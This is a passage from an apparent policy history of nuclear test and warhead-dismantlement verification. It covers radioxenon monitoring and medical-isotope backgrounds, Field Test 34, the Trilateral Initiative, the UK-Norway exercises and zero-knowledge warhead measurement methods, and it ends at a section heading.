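A new model must pass a year of tests before it can join the network, usually six months at the manufacturer or developer and six at a station. The supplier must also provide manuals, maintenance plans and prototype analysis software. These demands are reasonable for equipment whose data may support an accusation against a state, but they make suppliers wait longer for a sale.

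The American system, Xenon International, shows how long it can take to bring a national design into the network. NNSA's *New nuclear explosion monitoring capability achieves significant milestone* lists three US government bodies behind it (NNSA, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and a State Department disarmament fund), alongside the national laboratory and the manufacturer. CTBTO had expected acceptance tests to begin in early 2019. *Initial Operational and Processing Experience for Data from the First Commercial Unit*, by O'Mara, Davies and colleagues, reports that General Dynamics, a US defence contractor, bought the first commercial system in January 2023 and received it 16 months later. Engineers then spent almost a year testing it with CTBTO staff, and found an error in how CTBTO's analysis software handled its data. The first unit in the network started up in Charlottesville, Virginia,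 in March 2025. France has lent CTBTO one of its own new systems for training in Vienna, according to CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025).

### Medical isotopes and the civil background

More sensitive equipment also picks up more xenon from peaceful sources. The largest are a handful of plants that make molybdenum-99, which hospitals use to make a tracer for medical scans. The plants irradiate uranium for several days and then dissolve it, which releases xenon. *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution to the global xenon* explains that because the irradiation is short, the mix of xenon isotopes can resemble that from a bomb. Power reactors produce far more xenon, but most of it stays sealed inside the fuel rods.

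Isotope plants can release far more radioxenon than power reactors. *A Method for Identification and Assessment of Radioxenon Plumes by Absorption* puts xenon-133 emissions from a power reactor in Europe or North America at up to 10^11 becquerels a day. In some cases, an isotope plant has released 10^15 becquerels within hours, ten times what Auer and colleagues expect from a one-kiloton underground test.

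Comparing the four forms of xenon often cannot show whether they came from a test or a civil source, because stations rarely detect all four. At the Schauinsland station, only 10 of 995 samples taken from 2004 to 2008 contained measurable amounts of all four, and their ratios matched civil sources. The usual xenon-133 level there was about one millibecquerel per cubic metre, but peaks reached 253. Such a peak could easily hide a weak signal from a test.

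*Measurements of Worldwide Radioxenon Backgrounds* notes that very few details of the radioxenon background were known when experts designed the network. Voluntary contributions have since paid for much of the research on it. The European Union has supported CTBTO since 2006 and began funding a study of the xenon background in 2008. Saey, Ringbom and colleagues (2013) measured radioxenon in the air in Belgium, Germany, Kuwait, Thailand and South Africa, and their results supported the view that a few large sources account for much of the world's background.

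Japan funded similar measurements in the region around North Korea. Two transportable systems began operating in Horonobe and Mutsu, Japan, in early 2018. CTBTO planned to run the Horonobe system for two years and the Mutsu system for one, but both were still operating in 2025, when a third started up in Fukuoka. The EU took over the cost of running the first two, according to *Preliminary Analysis of Ongoing Temporary Radioxenon Noble Gas Background Campaigns in Japan* (2023). Donors had treated the measurements as a short project, but the measurements have to continue because the xenon background changes whenever a plant opens, closes or alters its production.

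Governments have also worked with the isotope producers whose plants release xenon. NNSA hosts workshops where they meet specialists in test detection, and supports a project called STAX that studies what the plants release. Australia's nuclear agency has given researchers daily figures for past releases from its plant in Sydney. With such data, analysts can calculate how much xenon a known plant should have added to a station's reading and look for any excess. But the method depends on producers' cooperation and accurate weather models, and it does not reduce the releases.

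A plant can reduce its xenon emissions by holding the gas while it decays. After 30 days, about 2 percent of the xenon-133 is left. The equipment costs money and doesn't benefit the plant's medical customers, and the CTBT sets no limit on civil xenon releases. Unless national regulators require the equipment, producers will install it only if they volunteer or a government pays.

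## Inspecting warheads without revealing their design: government research, 1967 to 2002

Seismometers, satellites and xenon detectors can reveal nuclear explosions. An agreement to reduce warheads also requires a way to check weapons in storage or waiting for dismantlement. The US-Soviet missile treaties mostly avoided this problem by limiting missiles and launchers, which satellites can count, but warheads are too small to count this way. In 1992, a CIA official told Congress that Russia had 30,000 warheads, plus or minus 5,000 (Bukharin and Luongo, 1999, *U.S.-Russian Warhead Dismantlement Transparency*).

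In most modern warheads, conventional explosives surround a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium called the pit. The explosives compress the pit and start a nuclear reaction, which sets off a second stage. US officials consider a warhead dismantled once workers have separated the explosives from the pit.

An inspector who sees a pit leave the plant still has to know that a real warhead went in. Otherwise the host could send in dummies, bring out spare plutonium and keep its weapons. The measurements that would confirm a warhead is real, above all an X-ray, also show how it is built, and a rival could use that knowledge to find weaknesses in the weapons the host keeps. The host also has a legal reason for secrecy, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire the bomb. Anderson, Beach and colleagues (2012), in *Verification of Nuclear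 Weapon Dismantlement*, report that Britain and some other states take this to mean that inspectors must not learn any design information.

### Field Test 34

In 1967 the US Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) ran a four-month exercise at four nuclear plants, called Field Test 34, to try to measure how much secrecy the United States would have to give up to convince an inspector. The United States was then proposing to transfer up to 60 tonnes of weapons uranium to peaceful uses, and Soviet inspectors would have wanted proof that it came from real weapons. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) describes the exercise, drawing on the declassified final report.

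The organizers presented 40 real weapons and 32 fakes for dismantlement. The 26 inspectors, nearly all serving American officers with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry, had to say which were real. They worked in teams of two or four, with different levels of access. The organizers also counted the classified facts exposed at each level throughout the exercise, including during plant visits and inspections of leftover parts.

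| Level | What inspectors could do with a weapon | Correct judgments | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examine, weigh and measure the outside | 48% | 34 |
| 2 | Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 68% | 41 |
| 3 | Also take photographs and use neutron and gamma-ray detectors | 75% | 60 |
| 4 | Also study X-ray plates | 80% | 112 |

At the lowest level the inspectors were guessing. Someone who called every object real would have been right 56 percent of the time, because 40 of the 72 were real. The second level raised accuracy by 20 percentage points and exposed only seven more secrets. The highest level exposed another 52, all through X-rays, but raised accuracy by only five points. Even that small gain is uncertain, because four-person teams did worse with X-rays than without them. The improvement may have been limited partly because the organizers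 had designed one of the four types of fake to fool inspectors at every level.

The plants did not try to hide anything, so the counts overstate what a prepared host would reveal. The inspectors noticed only 56 percent of the classified items in front of them. The organizers thought a specially built plant with tight restrictions could protect nearly all the secrets, but expected such restrictions to leave inspectors with very little confidence.

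The test also covered uranium and plutonium from the weapons. Inspectors analysed samples in the host's laboratories, or watched technicians do so, while staff secretly falsified some of the results. For example, staff remotely adjusted an instrument to show 2 percent more uranium-235 than the sample contained. Inspectors detected seven of 187 such deceptions, or about 4 percent, mostly because equipment failed or laboratory staff made mistakes. A separate team of three professional scientists from one of the plants missed all 12 deceptions in their samples. The final report still described a 4 percent chance of detection as a substantial risk for a cheat, which seems overstated. Its recommendation that inspectors have complete control of the equipment, preferably in their own laboratories, was more convincing.

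### Measuring a Soviet warhead in the Black Sea

In July 1989 Soviet scientists let foreigners take unfiltered radiation measurements of what they presented as an operational warhead. The Soviet Union wanted to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships, while the United States, which had deployed more of them, maintained that nobody could verify a limit. The Soviet Academy of Sciences invited a team from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, aboard the cruiser *Slava*, which was carrying one nuclear-armed missile. The US government discouraged the trip because it did not want to set a precedent for Soviet visits to American warships.

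The Americans placed a germanium detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead for around 20 minutes. Radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and the recording clearly showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239. It also contained signs of uranium-232, which indicated that the uranium had come from reprocessed reactor fuel. Most analysts agree that this single measurement revealed no sensitive design information. Thomas Cochran, who led the team, thought that a series of readings from different distances might have revealed some, such as how far apart the warhead's two stages were.

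Soviet scientists also tested detection from further away. A helicopter carrying neutron detectors flew past at distances of 30 and 80 metres and identified the part of the ship that held the warhead. A gamma-ray detector on a passing vessel failed to find it. The helicopter's detectors could only show that something was emitting neutrons, and could not identify the type of warhead.

The close-up measurement was limited too. Anderson and colleagues mention a suggestion that the object was not a warhead. A gamma-ray spectrum can show that weapons material is present, but it does not prove that it is part of a working bomb. In 1990 the two governments agreed to a limit of 880 long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea, with annual declarations and no inspections.

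### Attributes and templates

Scientists developed two ways of checking a warhead or its parts without giving the inspector a full measurement. In the first, the parties agree on a few attributes, meaning properties that the object should have, and the equipment reports only whether it has them. The Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began in 1996, chose three attributes for plutonium parts:

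- The container holds plutonium.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is 0.1 or less, as expected of weapons-grade material.
- The mass of plutonium is above a minimum agreed for each site.

A gamma-ray detector can check the first two, because the isotopes emit gamma rays at different energies. Measuring the mass also requires a neutron multiplicity counter. Plutonium-240 nuclei sometimes split on their own and release several neutrons at once. The counter records how often neutrons arrive in such groups, and a computer can use this to calculate the mass of plutonium-240. If that mass is 120 grams and the isotope ratio is 0.06, the object contains 120 ÷ 0.06 = 2,000 grams of plutonium-239. If the agreed minimum were 1.5 kilograms, the object would pass, and the inspector would learn nothing more about its mass.

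This method checks only the material, so a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass as easily as a weapon's pit.

The second method compares the object with a template, a stored recording of the radiation from a trusted item of the same type. Anderson and colleagues describe a way to make one in which the host gathers several objects that it declares identical and the inspector picks a few. A computer checks that their radiation matches and stores the average, without showing the data to either side. Both parties then lock the template away so that neither can open it alone.

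Templates can distinguish between types of warhead, although similar designs may be hard to tell apart. But if the objects used to make a template are all copies of the same fake, later copies will match it. Inspectors therefore need an independent reason to trust the original objects, such as having watched soldiers remove them from deployed missiles. A template also contains secret data that both sides have to guard for as long as they use it, whereas a list of attributes can be public.

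### How an information barrier works

Both methods require an information barrier, the hardware and software that keep the full measurement hidden. Anderson and colleagues reproduce a hypothetical American design from 2000 for gamma-ray measurements. An inspection with it would go roughly as follows:

1. The host puts the closed container in front of the detector. A tungsten shutter adjusts how much radiation gets through. Outsiders do not know exactly how wide the shutter is, so they cannot easily work out the strength of the source.
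2. The detector passes its readings to a computer with most of its parts on one board. A simple computer is easier for both sides to examine.
3. The computer compares the readings with the agreed attributes or the template.
4. A one-way connection, such as an optical fibre, carries the answer to a basic display, and nothing can travel back.
5. Throughout the measurement, a metal enclosure blocks stray signals from the electronics. A separate circuit reacts to any threat to the data, such as someone opening the enclosure.

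Some designs added further protection. Brookhaven National Laboratory's CIVET system used a computer with no permanent memory, so it could not store classified readings.

### Why authentication and certification conflict

An information barrier hides the data that an inspector would use to check whether the instrument is working as claimed. After Field Test 34, inspectors had little reason to trust a green light on the host's equipment. The surest way to authenticate a device would be for the inspector to take it home after the inspection and dismantle it. But by then the device has measured a secret object, and the host cannot be certain that it has kept no record. The host also has to certify the equipment before use and would prefer to do this in private, but that gives it an opportunity to tamper, which can make the inspector more suspicious.

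The members of the Trilateral Initiative considered two solutions. In the first, the IAEA would supply the equipment and the host governments would review it, which might take 18 months. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that the governments would have used secret review methods and might have rejected a device without giving a reason or returning it. In the second, which the negotiators preferred, the governments would build several identical copies, and the IAEA would take some away to examine and seal the rest for use. This works as long as the host cannot predict which copies the agency will take, since tampering with any copy then risks discovery.

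In 1997 the Department of Energy suggested another approach: measuring unclassified plutonium and uranium objects and showing the inspector all the data. This can demonstrate that the equipment can measure correctly, but it does not rule out a hidden switch that changes the result when a real warhead is inside.

### The 1997 study of dismantlement at Pantex

The Department of Energy had made that suggestion in *Transparency and Verification Options*, a study it began in late 1996 to prepare for a third strategic arms reduction treaty with Russia. Experts from its weapons laboratories and plants examined how Russian inspectors could monitor dismantlement at Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States takes its warheads apart. They compared four options, with and without the exchange of secret information about weapon design.

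| Option | Confidence without design secrets | Confidence with them | Time to prepare | Cost up to and including first inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor storage areas and follow warheads to the gate of the dismantlement area | Low | Moderate | 1 year | $2.5 million |
| 2. Option 1, plus permanent checks on everything entering or leaving a separate dismantlement area | Moderate | High | 2 years | $12 million |
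| 3. Option 1, plus following warheads to and from the rooms where staff take them apart | Moderate | Moderate to high | 1.5 years | $6.5 million |
| 4. Option 3, plus watching the dismantlement directly or by camera | Moderate | High | 2 years | $6.5 million |

Later inspections would cost $120,000 to $200,000 each, except under the second option, where a permanent team of inspectors would cost $5.5 million a year. The costs were planning estimates and the confidence ratings were the experts' judgments, so small differences mean little. Still, the ratings suggest that without design information, even watching the work would give inspectors no more than moderate confidence, and that seeing only a blurred or covered object would tell them little more than waiting outside.

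All the ratings assumed that the object arriving at Pantex was a real warhead, which the experts found much harder to establish. They ruled out X-rays even under an agreement to exchange secrets. They proposed following each warhead from its missile or military depot and comparing its radiation with that of the parts removed from it. This would shift much of the burden to the Defense Department, whose sites the study did not cover.

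Tracking a warhead depends on seals that show whether someone has opened its container. Bukharin and Luongo cite tests in which specialists defeated every seal within five minutes when nobody was monitoring it. Measuring radiation gave better results. Barth's report for Congress, *Nuclear Weapons* (1999), describes trials of three American systems, including CIVET, on real warheads and parts in late 1997 and early 1999. The Energy Department's experts concluded that the systems could distinguish types of warhead and match a type to its dismantled components. Because the weapons were also American, the trials did not test whether a suspicious foreign government would accept the results.

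### What the United States spent

Warhead inspection received only a small part of the money for cooperative verification. Of the roughly $130 million that the Energy Department spent on such research in fiscal 1990, about $75 million went to monitoring nuclear tests, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Radiation detection, the field closest to warhead inspection, received $12.9 million. The Defense Nuclear Agency concentrated on other problems:

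| Defense Nuclear Agency research, fiscal 1990 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Strategic missiles (mainly tags, seals and monitoring of factory gates) | 17.1 |
| Chemical weapons, with Army money | 14.5 |
| Yields of nuclear tests | 2.7 |
| Conventional forces in Europe | 1.0 |

ACDA, which had helped to run Field Test 34, was by then spending less than half a million dollars a year on all outside research. Implementing treaties cost far more. GAO's *Arms Control* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, cites a Pentagon estimate of $1.4 billion over three years for five treaties.

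According to Barth, the Energy Department's programme on warheads and weapons material received $6.5 million in fiscal 1997, $12.5 million in 1998 and $9.5 million in 1999. By the National Research Council's figures, the department's satellite systems for detecting nuclear tests received $45.1 million in fiscal 1997, about seven times as much as the warhead programme.

Some of this money paid Russian scientists. Official talks on exchanging information about warhead stockpiles began in 1994, but Russia ended them in autumn 1995. The two countries' weapons laboratories then started a quieter programme with a contract worth about $400,000. To avoid revealing secrets, they worked with hypothetical cases and models of dismantlement plants. By 1998 the Energy Department was spending about $10 million a year on the programme, and its leaders believed they could have equipment ready within 12 months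 of a political decision. That November the Russian security services stopped the work, then let it continue only slowly while officials reviewed it. Bukharin and Luongo link this to the 1997 Helsinki summit, where the two presidents drew attention to the obscure project by endorsing the monitoring of warhead destruction.

### The Trilateral Initiative

Through the Trilateral Initiative, the United States and Russia wanted to show that plutonium left over from the arms race would not go back into weapons. This was a narrower aim than monitoring dismantlement. Both countries already had voluntary inspection agreements with the IAEA, but these let them withdraw material at any time. The agency's usual methods also involved detailed measurements, which would have revealed secrets if the plutonium was still shaped like weapon parts.

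The negotiators considered four levels of verification. The lowest covered only material that the owner had already converted into a form with no secrets, which would have meant long delays and high costs. The second accepted secret parts but did not try to prove that they came from warheads. The third would have confirmed that they did, and the fourth would have begun when soldiers removed a warhead from its missile. The negotiators chose the second level because they thought the higher ones were too great a security risk. Under it, the IAEA would learn that a container held enough weapons-grade plutonium, but not whether the owner had given up a warhead.

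Over six years the three parties held 98 joint events and produced two main results. One was a model agreement between the IAEA and a state with nuclear weapons. The state would decide which material to submit, but could not return it to its weapons programme. Monitoring would continue until the material was used up, was too diluted to be usable, or came under another IAEA inspection arrangement.

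The other result was a prototype information barrier for the three plutonium attributes. Work on it led to AVNG, a large box that measured a container placed inside and showed a green or red light for each attribute. The system shut down if anyone opened the box while it was in secure mode. The experts did no comparable work on uranium, the other main weapons material. They also planned how to monitor full storage sites. Inspectors would sample enough containers to detect the removal of about 1 percent of the stock, which the group treated as the smallest loss that might matter strategically.

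### Why nobody applied it

The American and Russian governments ended the initiative in September 2002, declaring its task complete. Its working group reported that no technical problem would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the inspections. But the group was judging its own work, and the parties had still not settled how to authenticate the equipment, what to do if a container failed the test, when a state could consider material beyond recovery and stop inspections, or the cost. Mayhew reports one unofficial estimate of $10 million a year for equipment, inspectors and travel, about as much as the Energy Department was spending on its research with Russian laboratories.

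Mayhew believes the negotiators could probably have settled most of these questions with more time, and the main problem was the loss of political support. There is good evidence for this. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an actual agreement and did not get it. New presidents with other priorities had taken office in both countries. A separate agreement in 2000 on disposing of surplus plutonium had also drawn attention away from the initiative.

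The two governments also disagreed about what to submit, a dispute that better detectors could not have resolved. The United States wanted both sides to submit similar amounts of plutonium in similar forms. It planned to submit whole pits, while Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first.

The choice of the second level may also have weakened political interest. According to Bukharin and Luongo, Russia mainly wanted proof that the United States was destroying its reserve warheads, and the United States wanted the same for Russia's short-range weapons. The Trilateral Initiative could not provide either. Because inspecting secret objects was technically difficult, the negotiators had settled on a task they could manage but that neither government urgently needed.

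Later events suggest that better equipment alone would not have saved the project. American and Russian laboratories went on developing AVNG, demonstrated it in 2009 and reported further tests in 2010. The demonstrations satisfied Russian security officials, which brought the machine much closer to certification. The IAEA would still have had to authenticate it, but neither government asked the agency to do so. *IAEA Verification of Fissile Material in Support of Nuclear Disarmament* (Rockwood and Shea, 2015) based a wider inspection proposal on the initiative's technical and legal work. By 2015 Britain and Norway had also taken up the information barrier in their own joint project.

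## Warhead verification since 2000: joint exercises and measurements that hide the design

When the Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, no government was negotiating a treaty that would have let inspectors check warheads. Research continued anyway, and Britain led much of it. Britain was an unlikely leader because it had joined only one nuclear arms control agreement, the CTBT, and nobody had verified the cuts it made to its own stockpile (Plant 2019, *The Disarmament Laboratory*).

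Plant attributes the British programme partly to domestic politics. The Labour government elected in 1997 had decided to keep nuclear weapons, but many Labour members of parliament objected, and more than a quarter of Labour members voted against the policy in March 2007. Research on verification gave ministers some disarmament work to show these critics. The research could therefore continue without a treaty, but even a small programme could give ministers much of the political benefit.

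### A small team at Aldermaston

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which builds Britain's warheads, began its work on warhead verification with an 18-month study of what it would require. AWE's scientists judged in *Confidence, Security and Verification* (2000) that radiation measurements could give useful figures for a simple plutonium warhead but would be less accurate for complex designs, such as two-stage thermonuclear weapons. They doubted that such measurements alone would be enough for a treaty covering many countries' warheads. Inspectors would also need evidence of where a warhead had come from, and environmental samples that might reveal secret production elsewhere.

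The team then recorded radiation at each stage of dismantling Chevaline, a retired missile warhead. It also studied how a host might cheat, for example by adding other isotopes to imitate weapons material. AWE argued that a substitute cannot match both the real material's decay rate and the energies of its radiation. One suggestion was to let inspectors see part of the gamma-ray recording, but AWE thought any useful part would reveal too much.

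Britain spent £4.2 million on verifying nuclear arms agreements in 1999–2000, according to Hansard (2000), the record of the British parliament. The warhead team had only three full-time staff in 2000, so most of this money probably went to other work, such as monitoring nuclear tests. By 2011 the team had seven full-time staff, with part-time help from colleagues. Its division at AWE employed about 140 people in 2009, according to a ministerial answer reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

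The Ministry of Defence asked outside scientists to review the programme in 2011. Anderson and colleagues praised its plan for a closed dismantlement room with monitors at every exit. They were disappointed by how little the programme had published in ten years, and called its resources "seriously insufficient". But they lacked the security clearance to see AWE's internal reports, so they could not fully judge what the money had achieved.

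### Tests on real warheads with the United States

The British team had a much larger partner, the United States, which it did not mention in public. Their joint work began in October 2000 under a 1958 agreement that lets the two countries exchange nuclear weapons secrets. They could test equipment on real warheads because a faulty information barrier would reveal only what they were already allowed to share. The Americans also gained a chance to measure a warhead from outside their own arsenal. Plant suggests the partners kept quiet at first because the Bush administration disliked cooperative verification.

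A report by the National Nuclear Security Administration and the British defence ministry describes the first 15 years of their joint work but gives no costs. The partners began by comparing detectors. In 2003 and 2005 they made blind measurements, in which specialists examined sealed containers without knowing what was inside. Each technique could confirm some properties of the objects, but none could confirm every property a host might declare.

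Combining techniques worked better, especially when the equipment fired neutrons into the object and measured the response. This active method can detect material behind shielding that hides its natural radiation. But it exposes nearby staff to radiation and may reveal more about the design. Weapons plants restrict its use for safety reasons, so the most informative measurements may be the hardest to get permission for.

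The partners also rehearsed managed access, meaning arrangements that let outsiders into a secret site without showing them its secrets.

| Exercise | Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Burghfield, Britain, 2002 | Visit a weapons plant to prepare for inspections | Minor disagreements grew into mistrust before the teams began to compromise |
| Pantex, United States, 2006 | Learn enough to plan how to verify the removal of 200 warhead pits | The host could not have given the same access without sharing classified information |
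| Burghfield, 2008 | Track two types of warhead through dismantlement | Some equipment was imaginary, and a physicist did the information barrier's job by hand |
| Burghfield, 2011 | Monitor the dismantling of a realistic mock-up | The host's need to certify equipment conflicted with the inspector's need to authenticate it |

Small differences in how staff answered questions affected visitors' trust. At Burghfield in 2002, trained staff could answer freely, and they revealed no secrets. Pantex gave its staff scripted answers, which at first made the visitors wonder whether they were meeting real employees.

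The 2011 exercise was the most ambitious. The teams spent 18 months negotiating an imaginary treaty and preparing to inspect a mock-up that contained real nuclear material and simulated explosives. They built a temporary enclosure inside the plant, with cameras, seals and radiation detectors to show whether anyone had removed or swapped material.

Dismantlement starts with a warhead in one container and ends with at least two containers, one for the nuclear material and one for the explosives. Confirming that the first of these two holds nuclear material is fairly easy, because a signal above an agreed level is enough. Showing that the explosives container holds none is harder, because shielding could block the signal. The hardest task is to show that all of the warhead's nuclear material is in the container meant for it. Inspectors can either search everywhere else, which requires knowing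 every possible hiding place, or compare the total amount of nuclear material before and after dismantlement. The technology for that comparison was still incomplete in 2015.

The mock-up also exposed a weakness in an American instrument that estimated the minimum mass of plutonium. Its estimate depended heavily on assumptions about the object it was measuring. Scientists measured the mock-up again in 2013 and 2014, rearranging the nuclear material in the second round to see how the readings changed.

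The conflict over equipment led the two countries to begin designing a radiation monitor for doorways together in 2013. Both would understand it from the start, so neither would have to inspect a finished machine built by the other. They planned to demonstrate it in a working weapons plant. Joint design removes one reason for suspicion, but both sides still have to protect the finished monitor from tampering throughout its life.

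### The UK-Norway Initiative

Britain could share secrets with the United States, but most countries that might want to verify disarmament have no nuclear weapons and no right to such information. In March 2007 about 20 British and Norwegian specialists met in London to plan work on this problem. Persbo and Bjørningstad (2008), who came from two of the participating organizations, described one of the legal questions, which was whether a nuclear state would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty if it accidentally leaked design information to an inspector.

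The partners avoided the risk by using a fictional scenario and a mock bomb. In their exercises, Norway played "Torland", a nuclear state that had promised to dismantle ten nuclear bombs. Britain played "Luvania", a state without nuclear weapons, whose inspectors came to check one of the bombs. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, an ordinary radioactive source, instead of plutonium.

Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe the main exercise, held in Norway in June 2009. The inspectors first searched the rooms for hidden radioactive material and sealed possible exits. They marked each seal with glitter set in glue, in a random pattern that would be very hard to copy. After each stage of the dismantling, they compared photographs of the patterns and used an information barrier to check the container that supposedly held the bomb's core.

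AWE and two Norwegian institutes had each built a copy of the barrier from a common design. It showed a green light if it found the declared material and a red light if not, then deleted its data. It showed green on all four occasions during the exercise, but other parts of the inspection went less well:

- Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors could not seal the vehicles to their satisfaction.
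- The host had too few staff, so some inspectors were able to take measurements unsupervised.
- Covers over secret tools could also have hidden containers for smuggling material out.
- The host supplied the equipment used in the secure area, and nobody actually authenticated it during the exercise.

Both teams still reported high confidence that they had met their obligations. But the hosts were trying to demonstrate compliance, so the exercise did not measure how often the inspectors would have detected cheating. The inspectors also could not prove that the object they followed was a bomb of the declared type in the first place. The partners called this the initialization problem and left it unsolved.

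For the next exercise, in December 2010, the countries swapped roles and moved to an AWE site. This time the hosts were told to put security first and wait for the inspectors to ask for things. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the Norwegian inspectors received no building plans, could not learn how the containers were made, and left with an incomplete picture of the site. Persbo and Bjørningstad had warned that a cautious host might look like a dishonest one. Explosives and fire rules restricted the inspectors even more than they had expected.

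The partners then adapted their information barrier to check whether plutonium was weapons-grade. They tested it on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. They also wrote its software in two programming languages to see which version would be easier to authenticate.

The barrier worked in the laboratory, but its designers called it a research tool and warned that it would be difficult to use in the field. In 2016 they published the design, software and test data, so outsiders could look for flaws, which they could not do with most American and British equipment.

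Plant considers the early technical results modest compared with those from the work with the United States, and thinks the project was valuable mainly because it showed that a nuclear and a non-nuclear state could do such work together. This was useful because both governments had faced questions about whether the cooperation was legal. By 2015 the partners had also held six training exercises with King's College London for students from six countries, including Russia and Egypt.

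### Larger groups of countries

Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States first met in Britain in 2015 as a group later called the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. Two years later the group held a two-week exercise, LETTERPRESS, at a former nuclear weapons base at Honington in England. Participants practised monitoring warheads as the military withdrew them from service. Such checks might be useful in the next US-Russian treaty, but verified dismantlement would probably come later.

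The exercise used containers and casings from a retired British bomb and realistic handling procedures. A senior Swedish participant told Plant they had never learned as much in two weeks. The group had wanted an exercise it could repeat to train others, but Plant thought a repeat was unlikely because of the cost and Britain's small budget. The partners published no detailed report, so other countries could learn little from the exercise.

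The United States also launched the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification in March 2015, and more than 25 countries joined. They identified 14 steps in a warhead's path from deployment to the disposal of its parts, then reviewed which technologies could monitor some of those steps. In 2019 France and Germany hosted an exercise in Jülich, Germany, in which an international team inspected a mock dismantlement.

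### Measuring a warhead without recording its secrets

An information barrier measures something secret and then hides it, so both sides have to trust the electronics. In 2014 Alexander Glaser and colleagues at Princeton proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. They borrowed an idea from cryptography called a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

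The method compares a warhead with a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. A machine fires neutrons at the object, and many detectors behind it count those that get through. The pattern of counts would reveal the design, so the host privately gives each detector a starting count, called a preload.

Suppose 3,200 neutrons would pass through a genuine warhead and reach one detector. The host preloads that detector with 1,800 counts, so the total will be 5,000. A detector behind a denser part of the warhead might receive only 2,100 neutrons, so the host preloads it with 2,900. With a genuine warhead in place, every detector ends up near 5,000. The inspector already knew that number, so the result reveals nothing about the design.

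Because neutrons arrive at random, the counts typically vary by about the square root of the expected count, so a total of 5,000 would vary by about 71. The preload has to vary in the same way. If it were always exactly 1,800, only the 3,200 neutrons from the measurement would vary, by about 57. An inspector who saw enough repeated measurements could square this variation to recover the secret count. If the preload also varies randomly around 1,800, the total varies by about 71 at every detector, and the inspector can't use the variation to find the secret count.

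If a fake let 10 percent more neutrons through, the detector would count about 3,520 and the total would be 5,320. That is 320 above the expected 5,000, or about 4.5 times the normal variation, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A fake that let only 2 percent more through would add 64 counts, less than the normal variation. To catch it, the inspector would need to measure for longer. With 25 times as many neutrons, the expected total would be 125,000, the normal variation 354 and the excess 1,600, again about 4.5 times the variation.

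A dishonest host could choose preloads that made a fake look genuine. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors with supposedly identical preloads, and the inspector randomly decides which set to use on the reference item and which on the item under test. If the host has matched one set to the real warhead and the other to a fake, there is a one-in-two chance that the inspector will use each set on the wrong item and expose the fraud. After five independent rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32.

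According to the abstract quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, the Princeton group's calculations showed that the method could distinguish well between a complete object and one with material missing. In 2016 the group demonstrated the method on arrangements of metal cubes, which are much simpler than a warhead. The detectors contained tiny droplets that turned into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so the host could preload the detectors without electronics.

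R. Scott Kemp and colleagues at MIT published a different method in 2016. High-energy photons pass through the warhead and then hit a foil whose composition only the host knows. Certain isotopes absorb photons of particular energies and emit them again. Detectors record the photons coming from the foil, a signal that depends on both the foil and the warhead. The inspector can compare the signals from two warheads but cannot separate out the warhead's contribution. The foil acts as physical encryption, with no software to inspect. In 2018 MIT researchers tested the method on mock warheads made with depleted uranium and detected substituted material.

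Kemp called the system "unspoofable", which is too strong a claim for a complete inspection. Like templates, both methods depend on a genuine reference item, so the initialization problem remains. If the host positions a real warhead badly, the result could be uneven and reveal part of the warhead's design. The Princeton method also needs a neutron source, which weapons plants may not permit.

Public money also supported this university work. In 2014 NNSA awarded $25 million over five years to a consortium led by the University of Michigan, with Princeton and MIT among its members, and in 2019 it made an award of the same size to a successor consortium. The awards were meant to train future staff for the national laboratories and to develop new methods. At $5 million a year, each was small compared with the cost of satellite sensors, but it gave students a way into a field with almost no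 commercial employers.

### Does the field learn from its own work?

Two decades of projects produced many prototypes but no agreed way to compare them. Bonin, Uribe and colleagues complain in *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment* (2020) that the field has no equivalent of a car's "miles per gallon". Someone choosing between two information barriers cannot look up how much information each might leak, or how much a better barrier would add to an inspector's confidence.

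The IAEA has such measures for civil nuclear material. It defines how much missing material matters and how quickly inspectors should notice, and it can estimate the chances of detection and of a false alarm. Bonin and colleagues at Sandia want warhead researchers to agree on similar measures by starting from the aims of an inspection and working down to each device. A 2016 study by four American laboratories had already suggested some, such as the time needed to detect a discrepancy.

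The history of the exercises supports their complaint. Field Test 34 recorded how often inspectors identified fakes and how many secrets they saw. Four decades later, the British and Norwegian teams reported only "high confidence" and acknowledged that they had no way to measure it. The question of how to know the first warhead is genuine also came up in the 1997 Pantex study, AWE's work in 2000 and the 2009 exercise.

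The British and Norwegian researchers concluded that equipment designed without a particular treaty in mind might be unusable in practice, because each agreement would set its own limits on access and information. A device's score on a common measure in one setting might therefore be a poor guide to its value in another. Still, researchers could publish error rates for a few standard scenarios, which would give governments a better basis for deciding which projects to continue.

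Some repetition is also useful. Bonin and colleagues point out that arms control has always alternated between progress and failure, and that scientists kept working together through the failures. The Group of Scientific Experts, for instance, had a tested monitoring design ready when test ban talks began. The newer warhead projects often drew on the same pool of specialists, who tried to build on results from the other projects. Each exercise may add little technically, but it gives more people experience that they cannot get from reading reports, particularly secret ones. This argument is weaker for projects that publish nothing and involve the same few people.

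### After New START

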